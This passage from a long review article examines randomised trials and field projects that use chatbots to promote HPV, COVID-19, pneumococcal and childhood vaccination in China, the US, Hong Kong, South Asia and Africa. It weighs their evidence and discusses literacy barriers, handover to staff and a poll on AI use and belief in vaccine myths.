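The rural ratio is so high because only three of the 428 rural parents in the comparison group vaccinated or booked. If two more had done so by chance, the ratio before adjustment would have fallen from about nine to less than six. The safer conclusion is that the chatbot worked about as well in rural areas as elsewhere, even though some rural parents had trouble logging in or staying connected.

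The results by education are also encouraging. Parents with a junior middle school education or less gained about as much as university-educated parents. The result for parents with a senior high school education is less certain, partly because there were fewer of them. However, schooling is only a rough guide to literacy, and every participant had to complete two online questionnaires. The trial therefore supports offering such a chatbot to parents with little schooling who can read, but it doesn't show whether one would help parents who cannot.

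### What moved parents if willingness did not

Parents offered the chatbot got slightly better at recognising rumours. Both groups judged four rumour statements before and after the two weeks. The average score rose from 2.5 to 2.7 in the chatbot group and stayed at 2.4 in the other. The chatbot group's knowledge also improved slightly, from 3.9 to 4.3 out of six, while the other group's rose from 3.7 to 3.8. The chatbot group's gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but these parents still misjudged an average of 1.3 of the four rumours.

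The share of parents willing to vaccinate fell from 74.3% to 70.9% among those offered the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% among the rest. Confidence in the vaccine rose slightly in both groups, by 5.1 points with the chatbot and 2.5 points without it, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

The most likely explanation is that the chatbot mainly affected parents who already wanted the vaccine. Nearly three-quarters said at the start that they were willing, yet none had booked. The willingness scores also suggest this, because the researchers counted every parent who vaccinated or booked as strongly willing. If most of the additional parents who vaccinated or booked in the chatbot group had started out unwilling, this rule alone would have raised that group's willingness by several points relative to the other group. The actual difference was less than one point.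 A drop in willingness among other parents could have hidden such a gain, but that explanation is less simple.

Practical information may have helped willing parents act. The chatbot gave parents information from its database on where to get the vaccine and how to make an appointment, and many asked about cost, eligibility and availability. Parents may also have booked while consulting a health professional. The chatbot group had about 14 vaccinations or bookings for every 100 parents who consulted a professional, compared with about 10 in the other group. These similar rates would make sense if the chatbot worked largely by sending parents to a nurse or doctor, although the trial does not show that the parents who consulted a professional were the same ones who vaccinated or booked.

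The reminders may also have worked without the conversations. The researchers matched 1,051 parents in the chatbot group to a recorded conversation, and 69 of them (6.6%) vaccinated or booked. Of the 243 parents with no matched conversation, 23 (9.5%) did. The difference could be due to chance, and some unmatched parents may have used the chatbot under different details or through a relative. Still, if conversations were the main reason parents acted, those with a recorded one should have acted more often.

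Parents who used the chatbot more than twice were about twice as likely to act as those who used it once or twice. The difference was similar between parents who tried its warm "nurse" and those who used only the formal "expert". Parents who asked more than ten questions were no more likely to act than those who asked fewer. Hou and colleagues take the nurse result as a sign that simple, conversational language works better, but parents chose how often to log in and whom to talk to. Someone already planning to book has more reason to come back and ask a nurse about appointments.

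The study has other weaknesses. Willingness was one of two main outcomes in the original plan, but the researchers made it a secondary outcome after a pilot study and talks with local health officials, who had given them access to vaccination records. They settled the final plan before formal enrolment began, so they do not appear to have been hiding a disappointing result. Under the original plan, though, the chatbot would have succeeded on one main outcome and failed on the other. The researchers also could not be sure that the same parent answered both surveys, and children in the two groups attended the same schools and may have talked to one another. Several researchers belong to groups that have received grants from vaccine manufacturers, including Merck, which makes an HPV vaccine, although the funders had no role in the study.

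### Chatbots against government web pages

The 1,297 parents in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues were much more reluctant than the Chinese parents. On average, they rated their likelihood of vaccinating their child against HPV within a year at 27 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their strongest reason for hesitating was worry about side effects.

The researchers recruited these parents in the United States, Canada and Britain in the spring of 2025. About a week after the first survey, they randomly assigned the parents to four groups of about 324. One group received no message, and another read their own government's HPV pages. The other two groups talked to GPT-4o, one in its usual style, often with paragraphs and bullet points, and the other in a conversational style with no more than three sentences per message. The table shows how much each approach raised parents' intentions compared with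 no message.

| Approach | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government web pages | 13.5 points | 6.1 points | 5.9 points |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 points | 3.3 points* | 3.7 points* |
| Chatbot, conversational style | 8.4 points | 3.8 points | 3.0 points* |

*Not statistically significant.

All three approaches worked at first. The effect was about half a standard deviation for the pages (Cohen's d = 0.53) and the usual-style chatbot (0.48), and about a third of a standard deviation for the conversational one (0.33). The conversational chatbot did significantly worse than the pages, although earlier research had suggested that an informal tone might make people more receptive.

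After 45 days, only the pages had a statistically significant effect, but this does not prove that their effect lasted better than the chatbots'. The usual-style chatbot's remaining effect narrowly missed significance, and the gap of about two points between it and the pages could easily be chance. A larger trial might have found that both had small, similar effects. The researchers planned for 431 parents in each group but recruited about 100 fewer.

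The conversations were also not very interactive. Parents typed an average of 63 words, and the usual-style chatbot replied with 821. The government pages were 589 to 680 words long, so parents in that chatbot group mostly read a longer text aimed at their main objection.

Parents in the web page group had to wait three minutes before moving on, about the time an adult needs to read 650 words, and almost all said they had read the pages carefully. The trial therefore measured the effect of reading a page, whereas the Chinese trial measured the effect of offering a chatbot and included parents who ignored the offer.

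The chatbots also had a three-minute minimum, and more parents gave up on them. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents started the survey on the day of the conversation but did not answer the main question, compared with 9 in the web page group and 11 in the group without a message. Parents who dropped out were slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, but cannot rule out that the chatbots put off some of the parents who most needed to be reached.

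No approach detectably increased vaccination. By day 45, parents across all four groups had reported 82 vaccinations. Compared with no message, the odds of vaccination were 1.72 times as high with the usual-style chatbot (margin of error 0.89 to 3.31) and 1.57 times as high with the pages (0.82 to 3.03). These results are compatible with a slight fall, no change or a large increase. They do not establish that better intentions led to vaccination or rule out an effect of the chatbot on it.

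Other signs of action were just as weak. American parents received a link for booking a vaccination at a pharmacy, but nobody in the web page group clicked it, and the chatbots made no clear difference. Alison Buttenheim, one of the study's researchers, told Penn Engineering that "it takes a lot to convert intention into action." Persuading parents about one vaccine also did not make them more willing to give their children flu or COVID-19 vaccines.

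The kind of action probably matters as well. Sehgal and colleagues cite their earlier trial on bowel cancer screening, in which a chatbot made people more willing to take a stool test but not to have a colonoscopy, which takes more time and effort. Getting an HPV vaccine is much easier than having a colonoscopy, but a parent may still have to find a clinic, make an appointment and take the child there.

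### Two trials in Hong Kong

Li, Li and colleagues, in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, tested whether a longer programme could change attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. The 177 participants either completed a weekly online lesson for five weeks and talked with a chatbot called Auricle, or received links to government websites on the same subjects. Auricle used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that avoids arguing with people and instead helps them explore their mixed feelings.

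Participants' attitudes to the vaccine often differed from their behaviour. The researchers counted people as hesitant if they had refused the vaccine or had taken it only because a government, school or employer required it. Of the participants who met this definition, 78% had already had three doses, so most of them could not have been identified as hesitant from their vaccination records.

The programme did not significantly reduce hesitancy, its main target, but it raised people's readiness to have a COVID-19 vaccine from 2.7 to 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Readiness in the group that received links rose from 2.4 to 3.1. Trust in the government's vaccine information rose by about 15 points out of 100, compared with 2 points in the links group. Both differences were about half the typical spread of scores, but neither was statistically significant three months later. By six months, the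 groups' readiness was almost the same.

Even the early gains need caution because they only just reached statistical significance and the researchers report removing the "30% top outliers", an unusually large share. An alternative analysis using only complete answers gave similar results. Participants began the programme between October 2022 and May 2023, when many already saw COVID-19 as less of a threat. In interviews, some said they would have another dose only if the disease became more dangerous or the government required it. One wanted the programme to help elderly people contact the hospital and make appointments rather than just provide information. The trial did not measure whether anyone was vaccinated.

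A trial that did give practical help had better results. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, studied 374 people aged 65 and over who had never had a pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia. The vaccine was free, but 62% did not intend to get it in the next year.

The chatbot contacted people on WhatsApp once a month for four months and asked about their plans:

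- People with no intention of having the vaccine saw a video in which a doctor explained the danger of the disease.
- People who intended to have it at some point saw a video about its safety, with older people describing their mild side effects.
- People who planned to have it within a month received the addresses and opening hours of nearby hospitals, and the chatbot asked them to choose when and where they would go.

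Participants could also ask questions by text, voice or handwriting. The chatbot used AI to process the questions, but its replies were scripted. It matched keywords to answers that people had written in advance. Of the 164 questions asked, only nine fell outside the prepared answers, and staff replied to those later. This group's vaccine questions were apparently predictable enough for a script to handle, although most participants asked nothing.

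A chatbot also messaged the comparison group every month, but it sent everyone the same standard video, and staff answered any questions later. A year after the programme ended, 29.4% of the group with tailored messages had been vaccinated, compared with 18.7% of the comparison group. Everyone counted as vaccinated had sent a photograph of their receipt. The difference is about one extra vaccination for every nine people sent tailored messages, although the margin of error runs from one in every 5 to one in every 48.

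Because both groups received monthly messages, reminders alone are a less likely explanation here than in China. But the study cannot show whether the tailored videos, the help with planning or the quick answers made the difference. People also did not need much of the programme, completing an average of only 1.6 of the four sessions. About a fifth of participants had no more than a primary education. The videos and voice messages may have helped people who read slowly, but everyone had to be able to read and send messages on a smartphone.

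### Why the results differ

| Trial | What the chatbot group received | What the comparison group received | Last check | Effect on vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Repeated links to a chatbot using GPT-4 and checked material | Usual local promotion | Two weeks | More vaccinations and bookings |
| Sehgal and colleagues | One conversation with GPT-4o | Government web pages, or no message | 45 days | No detectable increase |
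| Li and colleagues | Five weekly lessons with a chatbot | Weekly links to government websites | Six months after the programme | Did not measure it |
| Wang and colleagues | Monthly tailored videos and prewritten answers | Monthly standard videos | A year after the programme | More vaccinations |

The weak comparison group in China explains part of the difference between the HPV trials, as the Pennsylvania team argues. The team's own usual-style chatbot also did better than no message, but it had no advantage over the government pages.

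A weak comparison can't be the whole explanation, because a chatbot can also outperform official material. According to Sehgal and colleagues, a chatbot based on GPT-4 raised parents' intentions to vaccinate against HPV more than a CDC brochure did in a US trial. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, the trial's report, describes brief text conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers measured intentions in the same session, and parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of conversation from the effect of spending longer on the subject, although the extra time may itself be a benefit of chatbots if people are happier to keep talking than to keep reading.

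Duration may matter less than it first appears. Chinese parents had two weeks of access, but they typically logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, close to the three-minute minimum in the other HPV trial. However, the Chinese parents could choose when to talk, and reminders kept the subject on their minds. Someone who opens the chatbot because a question has just come up at home may be more ready to act than a paid survey participant who talks to it at a scheduled time.

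The parents also differed. Fewer than 5% of Chinese girls aged 9 to 14 had had the HPV vaccine, so the unvaccinated included many daughters of willing parents. In the United States, about 60% of adolescents are vaccinated, and the parents of the rest are more likely to have refused the vaccine. A chatbot that gives willing parents an address and a reason to book can therefore succeed in China and have little effect in the United States. However, families in the Chinese trial had to pay for the vaccine, which may have discouraged some of them, and the trial could not show how many more would have acted if it had been free.

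The studies also measured different outcomes. Hou's team counted bookings as well as vaccinations. A booking takes only a few minutes, so two weeks is enough to find an effect on bookings. If the team had counted only vaccinations, their main result would have been based on 18 girls. Sehgal's team asked about completed vaccinations, which take longer and are harder to increase. Wang's team allowed a year and offered a free vaccine, which gave people the best chance of acting on a decision.

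The type of system seems to explain the least about why results differed. The scripted chatbot for older people has the clearest evidence of an effect on completed vaccinations, while one of the most advanced models of its time did no better than a web page. The two systems promoted different vaccines to different people, so this doesn't show that scripts are better than language models. But both chatbots that led more people to act were part of wider efforts that contacted people repeatedly and told them where to get vaccinated, whereas the three-country trial tested a single conversation meant mainly to persuade.

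None of the trials shows what happens when a hesitant parent uses an ordinary chatbot at home. Sehgal's team came closest by using a widely available model, but they told it to encourage vaccination and gave it the parent's main objection. The next US trials may test chatbots in more realistic places. Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* describes plans to compare an HPV chatbot with a CDC pamphlet online, then test the chatbot in Baltimore clinics, including paediatricians' offices. In a clinic, a parent who changes their mind could have the child vaccinated at the same visit.

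### AI use and belief in vaccine myths

Polls can reach people who use ordinary chatbots, but they cannot easily show how the chatbots affect them. In May 2026, KFF asked 2,480 US adults about four false vaccine claims. Among those who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% said it was probably or definitely true that MMR vaccines had been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never used AI for health advice.

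The gap was larger for social media, at 37% of weekly users compared with 16% of people who never used it for health. Weekly social media users were also more likely to believe all four claims. Weekly AI users were more likely to believe the claims about measles vaccines and the claim that mRNA vaccines change people's DNA. KFF does not report the same pattern for the claim that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus.

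These differences remained after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and political party. So the link with AI is not simply due to, for example, younger people using chatbots more and also believing more myths. But factors the pollsters didn't measure or include could still contribute to it.

Trust in doctors may be what is missing. KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026) reports that 39% of adults without a health professional they trusted to answer their questions leaned towards the autism myth, compared with 24% of those who had one. The gap was wider for the claim about COVID-19 deaths (46% and 24%). People without a trusted provider may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask, and Fierce Healthcare reports that users cite difficulty reaching and affording care. People may also have lost trust in doctors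 because they already believed the myths.

An invented example shows how this could produce KFF's result without chatbots changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 adults distrust doctors, and that half of them believe the autism myth, compared with 10% of the other 600. Suppose also that half of the distrustful adults use AI for health every week, compared with 20% of the rest.

| Group | Weekly AI users | Believers among them | Other adults | Believers among them |
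|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust doctors | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Trust doctors | 120 | 12 | 480 | 48 |
| Total | 320 | 112 (35%) | 680 | 148 (22%) |

Belief in the myth is 13 points higher among the AI users, but only because more of them distrust doctors. Within each row, they are no more likely to believe it than anyone else. Controlling for age or education would not remove the gap unless age or education were closely correlated with distrust.

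Social media could produce a similar pattern. Someone who sees a video about vaccine injuries might then ask a chatbot about it, and KFF does not list social media use among the controls for its AI result. Beliefs could also lead to chatbot use, since a person who already suspects a cover-up has a reason to look for answers outside the clinic.

The poll does not rule out harm from chatbots. Audits suggest that chatbots nearly always reject the autism myth when asked about it directly, so plain questions and answers are unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. But people who argue with a chatbot or ask leading questions may get worse answers, and others may misread good ones. In this poll, KFF asked how often people used AI for any health advice, but not what they asked about vaccines or how the chatbot replied. It also measured belief and AI use at the same time, so the poll cannot show which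 came first.

Belief in the myths is more strongly linked to vaccination, although this link doesn't establish cause either. Among parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine, 57% leaned towards believing the autism myth, compared with 30% of those who kept up to date. Yet many of these parents were uncertain rather than convinced. KFF placed 45% of them in a "mixed middle" of people who gave both true and false answers to the four claims and were unsure about at least half. Among people who used social media for health weekly, 41% were in this group, compared with 21% of those who never used it. The difference for AI was smaller.

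For those parents, a trusted clinician may be a better place to start than a chatbot. KFF analyst Alex Montero says in CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation* that the findings underline the role health professionals may play. The poll cannot prove that having a trusted provider protects people from myths. In the Chinese trial, though, a chatbot nearly tripled the share of parents who talked to a provider.

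## Vaccine chatbots tried in low-literacy communities

Researchers and aid organisations have tried vaccine chatbots in poor communities in Pakistan, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and most users who gave feedback liked them. In two of the projects, people who used the chatbot or received its messages became more willing to vaccinate than a comparison group. But no project has yet shown that it increased vaccinations, and few appear to have reached many people who cannot read.

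Five of the projects worked as follows:

| Place | Type of evidence | Intended users | Language and form | What the chatbot offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya and Nigeria | Randomised trial | Facebook users who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine | Chat on Facebook | Prewritten replies to common concerns |
| Migori County, Kenya | Randomised trial | Community health workers and their patients | English and Dholuo, on WhatsApp | Facts about routine vaccines |
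| Varanasi, India | Trial without random assignment | Pregnant women and caregivers of young children in slum areas | Hindi text, audio and video on WhatsApp | Reminders and vaccine information |
| Karachi, Pakistan | Feasibility study | Parents of children under two | Urdu in Latin letters, by SMS and later WhatsApp | Expert-reviewed answers, with staff as backup |
| Yobe and other Nigerian states | The organisation's own figures | Parents | English text on WhatsApp | A menu of prepared answers |

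### The Facebook trial in Kenya and Nigeria

Rosenzweig and Offer-Westort describe a two-stage adaptive design in *Conversations with a concern-addressing chatbot increase COVID-19 vaccination intentions*. They first chose the replies for their scripted Facebook chatbot, then compared the chatbot with fixed messages.

In an adaptive experiment, researchers change people's chances of getting each version of a message as results come in. Suppose they have three replies to the worry that scientists developed the vaccine too quickly, and they send each reply to 100 people. The first reply makes 30 people more willing to have the vaccine, the second 20 and the third 10. The software might then send the first reply to 60% of the next participants and the third to 10%. Fewer people receive a weak reply, and the researchers learn more about the promising ones.

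The best reply may also depend on the person. *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Africa* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022) used a version of this method that takes participants' characteristics into account. The experiment, also in Kenya and Nigeria, tested 40 combinations of ways to discourage people from sharing COVID-19 misinformation.

The second stage is necessary because the reply that did best in the first may have done so partly by chance. If the researchers judged it on the same results they used to choose it, they would probably overstate its effect.

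According to the Center for Global Development, the finished chatbot increased willingness and intentions to vaccinate more than the fixed messages did, and the advantage was largest among people who had been most hesitant. This is encouraging because in the trial where people were talked out of conspiracy theories, the effect was smaller among those most committed to them. But hesitant people also have more room to change, since someone who starts at nine out of ten for willingness can gain only one point.

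### Community health workers in western Kenya

Stanford University and a local health organisation, the Lwala Community Alliance, tried to reach parents through health workers they already knew. The trial covers two areas of Migori County where 20–25% of children under five had missed routine vaccines, according to Stanford University's *Supporting CHWs as Vaccine Educators*. The researchers randomly assigned 79 community health units to two groups, whose workers would receive new training and a chatbot either immediately or after the study. Workers could share the chatbot with patients on WhatsApp.

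In *Supporting Community Health Workers as Vaccine Educators*, Hemmat, Johnston and colleagues report on 781 workers surveyed about two months after the training. More than 90% of those with the new tools found them helpful for talking to patients, and about 70% recommended keeping the chatbot unchanged. But this group did not score significantly better than the other workers on 15 true-or-false questions about vaccines. Both groups already had fairly positive views, averaging about 3.9 out of 5 on statements such as "vaccines are safe for children".

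The effect on parents matters more, and the team planned to study it next using patient surveys and children's health records. Even if vaccination rises, the trial will not show how much the chatbot contributed, because the same workers also received videos and illustrated guides. The workers told the researchers that they still needed better ways to explain complicated topics and win patients' trust.

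### WhatsApp messages in Varanasi

The Happy Baby Programme sent messages to families in slum areas of Varanasi, in northern India. Sidharth Rath of the Swasthya Plus Network, which designed the chatbot, says families received reminders before vaccination days and congratulations afterwards. The partners call the chatbot AI-personalised, but the study tested the effect of receiving messages and did not test asking the chatbot questions.

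*A Social Norms Intervention to Improve Vaccination Intentions* (Rimal, Ganjoo and colleagues, 2025) compared 626 people who received vaccine messages with 602 who received none. Another 651 received messages that also covered breastfeeding, handwashing and nutrition.

The vaccine messages made people more likely to believe that others vaccinate their children and approve of doing so. They also became more confident that they could get a child vaccinated and more willing to do it. The broader health messages also changed people's views of what others do and approve of, but the researchers report no similar gain in willingness. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that presenting vaccines as part of general wellbeing works better.

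The researchers did not assign people at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected the results. The researchers also report intentions rather than vaccinations. Still, the emphasis on what other people think suits these families, because relatives were their main source of vaccine information, according to the project's study of social networks.

### Bablibot in Karachi

The chatbot Bablibot, whose name means "Babybot", answered questions from parents in two lower-income areas of Karachi between March 2020 and April 2021. Siddiqi, Miraj and colleagues (2024) describe how it worked in *Development and feasibility testing of an artificially intelligent chatbot*. Parents wrote in their own words, and the software identified the topic and replied with information that doctors and vaccine experts had reviewed. It could also use the provincial vaccination register to find a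 child's next dose and the nearest clinics. A staff member replied when the software could not answer.

Few parents used Bablibot. Staff enrolled 2,202 at vaccination centres, showed them how to send a question and arranged monthly reminders, but only 210 sent a message. Another 467 people found Bablibot through word of mouth or other publicity, which included more than 100,000 text messages.

About 80% of the 874 conversations were about the vaccine schedule, late or missed doses, side effects or clinics. Parents asked when the next injection was due and whether they could delay it because of illness or the COVID-19 lockdown. Many had heard about Bablibot while having a child vaccinated, so the study gives little evidence about parents who refuse vaccines or believe conspiracy claims.

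The software passed 63% of conversations to a person at the first message and correctly completed 43% of those it kept. If both figures cover the same conversations, it correctly completed about 16% of the total on its own (0.37 × 0.43). Its completion rate rose to 61% in early 2021, after the team fixed technical problems.

Siddiqi and colleagues also report an average accuracy of 99.3%, but this figure is too flattering because a program that sorts messages into many topics can score highly partly by ruling out the topics that don't apply. The software scored about 87% on two stricter measures, which were how often the topic it chose was correct and how often it recognised a topic when one came up.

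In a voluntary survey with 307 responses, users gave the service a 90% satisfaction rating. People who got a useful answer may have been more likely to respond, and the researchers attribute part of the satisfaction to the staff who stepped in.

### Saheli in rural northern India

*Feasibility and acceptability of Saheli, a WhatsApp Chatbot, on COVID-19 vaccination*, by El Ayadi, Singh and colleagues, studied a chatbot for pregnant and breastfeeding women in rural northern India. As the title indicates, the study assessed whether the chatbot was practical and acceptable, not whether it increases vaccination.

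Several of the same researchers had already studied why these women were not getting a vaccine that was available. *The supply is there* (Diamond-Smith, Sharma and Duggal, 2022) points out that many women there have little freedom to travel or make decisions. It therefore concludes that educating women is not enough, and recommends involving their families and making sure that female health workers support vaccination in pregnancy. A woman convinced by Saheli's answers could still need a relative's permission to go to the clinic.

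### CARE's chatbot in Nigeria

CARE Nigeria, part of the international aid organisation, built a WhatsApp chatbot in 2022 and advertised it on Facebook with support from Meta. Users chose from a menu to find a clinic, see the vaccine schedule or read answers to common questions. TheCable's *WhatsApp chatbot helping Nigerian families cut through layers of vaccine misinformation* describes Hassana Salihu, a new mother in the north-eastern state of Yobe. Neighbours had told her that vaccines could make girls infertile and that clinics secretly charged for them. She used the chatbot to check the cost and find a clinic, then took her baby there.

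One mother's story can show how a chatbot might help, but not how often it does. CARE counted 15,000 conversations after 3.6 million people had seen its adverts, or about four for every 1,000 people who saw them. CARE also reports that 8% of people went from the adverts to the chatbot, against a target of 15%. The 8% is probably a share of the people who clicked an advert, rather than of everyone who saw one.

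Only 244 people completed CARE's survey. Of these, 60% said they better understood why vaccination mattered, and 77% said they would recommend the chatbot. The survey covered fewer than 2% of conversations and had no comparison group, so its results are weak evidence about the average user.

The adverts saying that vaccines were free did better than those showing a vaccine calendar or making a general appeal. Many parents may therefore have worried more about hidden charges than about safety, although an advert can also attract clicks simply because it offers something free.

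### Who the projects missed

Siddiqi and colleagues describe their setting as low-literacy, but the mothers they enrolled had a median of ten years of education. Parents who joined at a clinic had to own a mobile phone and have used text messages before, which excluded many people who cannot read.

Mothers' schooling was also linked to use. Only nine of the 185 enrolled families in which the mother had five years of schooling or less used Bablibot (5%), compared with 48 of the 347 in which she had more than 12 years (14%). The study measured schooling rather than reading or health literacy, and nine families are too few to show that a text chatbot suits parents with little education. Some parents who never used Bablibot told the researchers that only educated people could use it.

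Participants in the Varanasi trial needed regular access to a phone with WhatsApp, according to Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health's *Chatbot-based Intervention to Promote Vaccine Acceptance in Varansi, India*. Their child also had to be on a local health worker's list for vaccination clinics. The trial therefore excluded families that the health service had not registered, who may be among the least likely to vaccinate.

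For *More work for ASHAs?*, Jamison, Ganjoo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 health workers in the Varanasi areas chosen for the trial. ASHAs are women who work as community health workers in India. The workers said messages brought in parents who could read, but that they still had to visit others at home. One midwife asked how people who were "unable to read and write" would know to come. Some parents did not know how to use their phones, so helping them also became part of the workers' job.

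CARE's chatbot replied only in English, although the people CARE most wanted to reach in Yobe mainly speak Hausa and often read poorly. Hassana could follow the messages, but many of her peers could not. CARE later began translating the chatbot into Hausa, but the translation will not help people who cannot read at all or who lack a smartphone or network coverage.

### Prepared answers or generated ones

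Bablibot's conversations suggest that prepared answers can cover much of what parents ask. Questions about a clinic's opening hours or the date of a child's next dose can be answered without original writing, but they require accurate local records, which a general-purpose chatbot usually does not have. The Hong Kong chatbot for older people also handled nearly all its users' questions from a script, while training a model specifically for Nigerian vaccine questions produced more safety problems.

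Bablibot's bigger weakness was its poor understanding of questions. The team trained it on records from a vaccination helpline but had too few. Today's language models are much better at interpreting informal messages, so a new version could use one to work out what a parent wants and then send an expert-approved answer. This would prevent the model from inventing a dosing rule, though it could still choose the wrong answer.

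This arrangement works less well for rumours that have no prepared reply. When a new rumour appears, staff could write a reply, check it with local health workers and add it to the collection. Until then, the chatbot should tell users that it has no checked answer and offer to pass the question on.

Help with the practical steps may also matter more than asking and answering questions. The largest trial of a vaccine chatbot in a disadvantaged area took place in Chaco, a province in north-eastern Argentina, where 33% of eligible people had received a COVID-19 booster, compared with 91% in the city of Buenos Aires. The trial, reported in *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*, randomly assigned 249,705 people to a WhatsApp chatbot, a single one-way reminder or neither. The chatbot nearly doubled vaccination compared with the reminder, according to *Stakeholder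 Experiences With the Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Chatbot*.

That result is better evidence of an effect on behaviour than any from the projects in Africa and South Asia. But poor provinces don't necessarily have low literacy, and many people who had not had a booster had presumably accepted earlier doses. The Behavioural Insights Team, which worked on the Argentine chatbot, has planned a large randomised trial in Nigeria with HelpMum, the organisation behind the specially trained vaccine model. That trial could show whether the approach also works for routine childhood vaccines.

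### Text or voice

*Interventions addressing routine childhood immunization and its behavioral and social drivers*, a review, found two studies, in Mumbai and in Ibadan, Nigeria, in which automated calls to caregivers improved vaccination. The calls were recordings that could not answer questions, but people did not have to read them. In another immunisation trial, described by The Communication Initiative, researchers sent a matching voice call with every text message to include people who could not read.

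Many parents also want to talk to someone. Siddiqi and colleagues report that a government phone helpline in the same province received 2,327 calls a month in 2021, while Bablibot had 874 conversations in 13 months. The comparison is unfair because Bablibot was new and the team promoted it mainly in one city, but it shows that a text service should not replace a phone line.

A programme described by Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, combined recorded messages with live conversation. Parents received weekly drama stories and personal vaccination reminders by phone, and could join group calls to ask a health professional questions. Such calls suit people with basic phones, though a parent may not want to ask about a sensitive rumour in front of others.

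*Who Has the Time?* (2025), a study of chatbots for underserved women in India, chose WhatsApp because many people already use it and it carries voice, text and video. But parents need a smartphone and data to use it. Speaking a question may also be difficult on a shared phone or in a crowded home, so a chatbot that accepts voice should still let people type or tap instead.

AI systems can now hold spoken conversations over ordinary phone lines, as they did in the pilot in Zambia and Nigeria. However, the studies that link voice messages to more vaccinations tested recordings, not AI conversations. An AI could respond to a parent's particular worry, but it could also make a mistake that a person who cannot read would find hard to check.

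### Handing over to a person

Handing difficult questions to staff makes a chatbot safer and may make people more willing to use it. In interviews about Bablibot, six of ten users and nine of ten non-users said human monitoring made them comfortable asking it questions. But three users complained that when they tried it a second time, the reply came late or not at all.

Chatbots can take up a lot of staff time. If Bablibot had received as many questions as the provincial helpline and still passed on 63% of them, staff would have handled almost 1,500 conversations a month. Clinics would also need time for parents who seek advice after using a chatbot, as many did in the Chinese HPV trial.

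Health workers in Varanasi told Jamison and colleagues that messaging saved them some visits, but that they often had to record the same information on paper and again on a phone. A chatbot with separate records could add to this duplication. Connecting it to the official register, as the Karachi team did, would avoid some of it.

A chatbot can also support health workers when they talk with parents. Vaccinators in India who used a chatbot about the pneumococcal vaccine asked for a version that works offline, because all the study areas had connection problems. They also wanted a version for caregivers. If a worker can open a checked answer offline and explain it aloud, the parent doesn't need a phone or the ability to read. But this works only if the worker has time and the parent trusts them.

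### Families, communities and religious leaders

Engagement with CARE's chatbot reached nearly 40% in Yobe, far higher than in other states. CARE was already working with health workers and community leaders there, which fits the idea that people pay more attention to a chatbot when someone they know supports it. However, CARE had also designed the chatbot for Yobe, so it is unclear whether its local work caused the difference.

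CARE's communication officer, Habeeb Suleiman, said the chatbot had reached religious and traditional leaders as well as mothers. These leaders, along with fathers and grandparents, often influence whether a child gets vaccinated. A short voice message that a mother can forward to them may therefore do more to get her child vaccinated than a long private conversation between her and a chatbot.

Developers should also be careful about whose account of a community they rely on. In Varanasi, some health workers blamed refusals on Muslims or on "uneducated" parents, and described rumours that vaccines cause infertility. But the team's survey found no link between vaccination and either religion or education. All the workers interviewed were Hindu, while 27% of caregivers in the community belonged to other religions. A developer who relied only on the workers might build a chatbot to correct infertility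 rumours among Muslim parents when those parents mainly need time off work.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* examines the problem of people rejecting a chatbot's correct answers, in a study of 200 adults in Bangalore. The study covered a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache, but not vaccines. Indian doctors often treat these conditions with antibiotics, drugs to stop the diarrhoea or injections that guidelines advise against.

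The first 100 participants compared two chatbot conversations about each illness. The conversations were nearly identical until the end, when one chatbot followed the guidelines and the other recommended the familiar but inappropriate treatment. For the cold, the first advised rest, fluids and paracetamol if the fever rose, while the second prescribed antibiotics. The researchers read the conversations aloud to people who were not comfortable reading.

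Overall, 54% preferred the chatbot that recommended the familiar treatments, which is too close to half to show a real preference. But 72% of people who had not studied beyond grade 12 preferred it, compared with 36% of graduates. Some participants thought advice to rest was not treatment. Others described the chatbot that prescribed more as smarter or more human, although the two chatbots differed little except in their recommendations.

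The researchers then showed another 100 people the same overprescribing chatbot alongside one that gave the correct advice with a brief explanation. For the toddler, the correct chatbot said that medicine can stop diarrhoea quickly but that doctors do not recommend it for children under two. This time, 85% preferred the correct chatbot. Graduates were still more likely to choose it. Some people disliked the explanation because they expected a good doctor to be brief.

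A vaccine chatbot could use the same approach when a mother wants antibiotics for her baby's mild fever after an injection. It might reply, "Many people take antibiotics for a fever. This fever is usually the body responding to the vaccine, and antibiotics do not help with that." It should then explain how to keep the baby comfortable and when to go to a clinic.

The approach may work less well for parents who do not want the vaccine. People in the Bangalore study often wanted more treatment than they needed, and some thought injections worked better than pills, whereas a hesitant parent may want to avoid an injection. Participants also only chose between two screenshots, which had no practical consequences for them. In Varanasi, health workers described women with cleaning jobs who delayed vaccination because a child's fever would keep them from work. Explaining that the fever is normal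 would not replace the lost pay.
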